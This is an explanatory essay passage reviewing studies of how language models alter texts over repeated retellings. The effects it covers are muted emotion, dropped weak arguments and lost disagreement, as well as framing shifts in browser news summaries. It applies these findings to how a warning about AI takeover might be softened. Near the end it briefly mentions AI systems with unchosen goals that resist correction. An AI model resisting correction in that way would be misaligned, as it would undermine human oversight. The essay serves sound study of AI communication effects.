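An article about AI often covers several risks, and a summary has to leave some of them out. Ghafouri and Ferrara tested a similar situation with texts about housing and controversial campus speakers. Each text contained two strong arguments, which readily occur to people and seem relevant to them, and two weak ones.

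When language models retold a text containing all four arguments, they kept 25% of the strong arguments' key phrases and 14% of the weak ones'. When they retold each argument separately, the gap was small for housing, and for campus speakers they kept slightly more of the weak arguments' phrases. They kept 34% of the key phrases from an environmental argument for denser housing when it appeared alone, but only 14% when it appeared with the others. For an argument about physical safety on campus, they kept just under 30% either way.

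Weak arguments lost an average of 15 percentage points to competition, and strong ones lost 3. With only eight arguments, however, that difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). The measure also counts key phrases, so a good paraphrase registers as a loss.

Americans mentioned AI takeover as often as job loss in Pew's open-ended question, so takeover may not be a weak argument in an article about AI risks. The claim that developers can't check a system's goals is more likely to be a weak one, because few people would think of it unprompted.

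Disagreement was also easily lost. Another text set out three attributed views about data privacy, and on average fewer than one of them survived after 100 steps. The model tended to turn what "some observers" thought into a framework with principles or pillars. An article that attributed the takeover argument to some researchers and a reply to others might end up as a list of considerations for AI governance, with no sign that anyone disagreed.

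#### Emotion and the final rewrite

To study emotion, Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote five posts about leaving a job and moving to a new city, ranging in tone from flat to frantic. The most emotional post's rating fell from 6.75 to 3.65 on a 7-point scale. The second most emotional post's rating fell from 5.05 to 1.50, below that of a mild post that ended at 1.83. The posts wouldn't have changed order if they had only been moving toward the same level, so their wording probably mattered too. The emotion in these posts was also mostly excitement rather than fear.

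In a further study, each post had one main emotion. After 100 steps, 96% of the anxious posts were still mainly anxious and 94% of the angry ones were still mainly angry, although both had become somewhat less negative. Only 4% of the disgusted posts were still mainly disgusted. Most had become hopeful (61%) or anxious (33%).

The researchers then asked the model to share the final version with a human reader. The proportion of anxious posts that were still mainly anxious fell from 96% to 27%, and 55% became mainly hopeful. *One request to write for a person changed the anxious posts far more than a hundred requests to write for another AI.*

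This last step is closer to everyday use, because chatbots usually write their summaries for people. But it is much easier to find a hopeful side to worries about a new job than to a permanent loss of human control, so a model might not soften a takeover argument as much.

#### How people rated the results

Surveys of about 200 people each compared the original texts with the versions produced by the chain and the final rewrite. Participants rated the rewritten sweetener texts as more credible than the originals, by 0.6 points out of 7 for a tentative version and 0.9 for a confident one. Their willingness to share the texts also rose, especially for the tentative version, where it went from 3.2 to 4.2.

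Readers learned less from the rewritten library story, answering 42% of factual questions correctly, compared with 81%. They also found the rewritten campus text much less balanced. They found the emotional posts less genuine, and those who read the more intense one thought it less likely to stick with them (2.7, compared with 4.0).

A model's version of a takeover argument might therefore be easier to believe and pass on but harder to remember. It is uncertain whether it would be easier to believe and pass on, because people only said what they would share, and the sweetener texts contained no threat.

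### Why the two experiments seem to disagree

| | Acerbi and Stubbersfield | Ghafouri and Ferrara |
|---|---|---|
| Model | ChatGPT-3, January 2023 | Gemini 3.0 Flash |
| Instruction | Summarise and shorten | Share the important parts with another AI |
| Chain length | 3 steps | 100 steps |
| Measure of bad news or emotion | Share of original details retained | Rating of the whole text |

The difference in measures may explain much of the conflict, because both results can be true of the same summary. Suppose an article warns that machines could escape control and kill everyone, describes the author's terror and ends with some reasons for hope. A model might reduce it to "Some researchers warn that advanced AI could cause human extinction." This summary keeps the threat but drops the hope, so bad news has an advantage by the first measure. But most readers would find the summary calmer than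 the article.

Breithaupt and colleagues provide a partial test. They also used ChatGPT-3 and three steps, but asked readers to rate whole stories, and the ratings of happiness and sadness barely changed. They suggest that their result differs from Acerbi and Stubbersfield's because of the measure. However, they also used different stories and a different instruction, so they didn't isolate the effect of the measure. Their ratings also held steady rather than falling, so something besides the measure probably contributed to the drop in the Gemini chains.

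Chain length is a less convincing explanation. Acerbi and Stubbersfield found that most of the change happened at the first step, and in the Gemini chains emotion fell rapidly within the first ten steps. But Ghafouri and Ferrara didn't score emotion between the start and step 10, so their results don't show how calm the posts were after three steps.

#### Testing the task and the model

The instruction and the model can both affect where a chain ends. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, ran chains of 50 steps with six models and 20 starting texts. They told the models to rephrase a text without changing its meaning, take inspiration from it or continue it. For each combination of model and task, they fitted a line that predicts a property of the final text, such as how positive it is, from the same property of the original:

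final = I + s × original

If the slope s is between −1 and 1, repeating the process moves the level toward I / (1 − s), where I is the intercept. The researchers call this point an attractor and measure its strength as 1 − s. For example, suppose a text with an alarm level of 80 out of 100 ends at 44 and one with a level of 20 ends at 32. Then s is 0.2 and I is 28, so the attractor is at 28/0.8, or 35, and its strength is 0.8.

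The line shows where chains are heading but not why, because a pull toward a default and a constant push in one direction could produce the same line. Perez and colleagues also avoid assuming that language models have priors the way people do, so their result isn't a direct test of convergence to the prior.

Texts shifted more when the task was looser. Rephrasing largely preserved the mix of positive and negative texts, while the other two tasks produced more positive texts. Results also varied by model. Texts from Llama3-8B, a small model from Meta, settled at a less positive level than those from four of the other five models.

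A single retelling can also be a poor predictor of how a text will change over a long chain. When models were asked to take inspiration from a text, Mistral-7B at first produced less toxic writing than Llama3-8B, but after nine steps Llama3-8B's writing was much less toxic.

Ghafouri and Ferrara think that training models to be helpful and harmless probably helped mute the emotion. Perez and colleagues' results give this only limited support. When they compared two models with versions that hadn't received the final stage of training, they found no clear shift in how positive the end points were. But they tested much older models than Gemini 3.0 Flash, and they measured how positive the texts were, which isn't the same as how calm they were.

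Perez and colleagues' experiments show that instructions and models can affect the results, but they don't show that either caused this disagreement, because they didn't use the Gemini model or ask any model to shorten a text. To test this directly, researchers would give both models the texts and instructions from both experiments, then apply both measures to every result.

### Summaries in current browsers

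In *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) studied a single retelling by products that people use. They collected summaries of 13,777 American political news articles from Chrome, Edge and Perplexity's browser Comet in February and March 2026. The table shows the averages across the three browsers.

| | Articles with it whose summaries had less | Articles without it whose summaries had some |
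|---|---|---|
| Anger | 56.1% | 2.3% |
| Negativity | 34.8% | 8.8% |
| Fear | 21.2% | 11.7% |

The browsers usually made angry news calmer, but they reduced fear much less often and added it more often. This partly fits both earlier experiments, since threats remained in ChatGPT's summaries and anxiety remained in the Gemini chains until the final rewrite.

The two columns describe different sets of articles, so their percentages don't show whether more summaries lost fear or gained it. If fewer than about 36% of the articles expressed fear, more summaries would have gained it than lost it. Xia and colleagues used an AI model to label fear, and its labels matched those of human judges only 74% of the time. Some of the apparent changes in both directions are probably labelling errors.

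The Edge browser reduced fear in 27% of fearful articles and added it to 6% of the others, while Chrome reduced it in 20% and added it to 15%. Two people who use different browsers to summarize the same article about AI risk could therefore pass on different levels of alarm.

Older models didn't reliably make news less alarming when they summarized it, either. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) reports that, for most models tested on news interviews, 7.3% to 8.6% of summaries turned neutral material negative, and slightly more did the reverse.

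A summary can also change what a story emphasises without changing its tone. *Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) compared news summaries from 27 models with human-written ones. The models' summaries often showed more framing (selective emphasis that affects how readers interpret events), particularly in science and public health. A calm summary of an article about AI could therefore still give readers a different idea of the main danger.

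### Chains that mix people and models

Most real chains that include a model also include people. *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Social Networks* (Shiiku, Marjieh and colleagues, 2025) compared networks made up only of people, only of GPT-4o, and of both in equal numbers. Over 25 rounds, participants chose stories from their neighbours and elaborated on them. The original story was about a man called John whose cat was playing with his missing key.

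When only people took part, John, the cat and the keys stayed in the stories until the end. GPT-4o dropped them and gradually shifted to stories about space, with words such as "cosmic" and "celestial". The networks that mixed people and GPT-4o ended up with the most varied stories.

This looks like the opposite of the earlier result, in which people invented new details and ChatGPT repeated itself. The instructions probably explain much of the difference, because Shiiku and colleagues asked for creative elaboration and Breithaupt and colleagues asked for a retelling. A chatbot will probably change an article about AI risk more when asked to turn it into an exciting post than when asked to summarize it.

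Machines can also introduce an unfamiliar idea that people then preserve. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (2026) describes an experiment that placed three AI agents in the first generation of a chain. The agents spread a counterintuitive strategy that only one in 600 people had discovered alone, and it lasted through four later all-human generations. But people can't check a warning about a future takeover as easily as they can often see whether a strategy works.

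These experiments concern creativity and problem-solving. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* also studies creativity, varying whether a person plans, writes, reviews or revises a story that AI otherwise produces. None of these studies used a warning, so we can still only calculate how alarm changes in a mixed chain.

As an invented example, suppose that people expect an alarm level of 70 out of 100 and give the message they receive a weight of 0.5, while a model pulls messages toward 35 and gives them a weight of 0.2. If only people retold the message, it would settle at 70. If people and the model took turns, it would eventually alternate between about 39 after each model retelling and 54 after each human one. The model makes the whole chain calmer, but the alarm level an experimenter measured would depend on who retold the message last.

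### A calmer warning or a different one

When a language model retells a takeover argument, changes to the subject may matter more than changes to the tone. People can add alarm back from their own worries, but they can only restore a missing claim if they already know it.

The three-sentence argument contains only 31 words and names no other harm, so a model has little to cut and nothing to put in its place. The most likely result is a calmer version on the same subject:

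> Some experts warn that advanced AI systems could become difficult for people to control.

This summary leaves out the goals that nobody chose, the resistance to correction and the permanence. It is milder than the original, but the harm it describes is still loss of control.

A long article about several risks is more likely to change subject when a model retells it, because the model can drop takeover and keep job loss or misuse without inventing anything. The model could also keep takeover and drop the other risks, since ChatGPT's summaries preserved threats so well and takeover is the greatest threat among them.

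The calmer version could also lead the next person who retells it to change the subject. "Difficult for people to control" describes weak regulation or overreliance on chatbots about as well as it describes machines that resist correction. A reader who expects a familiar worry might tell a friend that *the government can't keep up with AI*.
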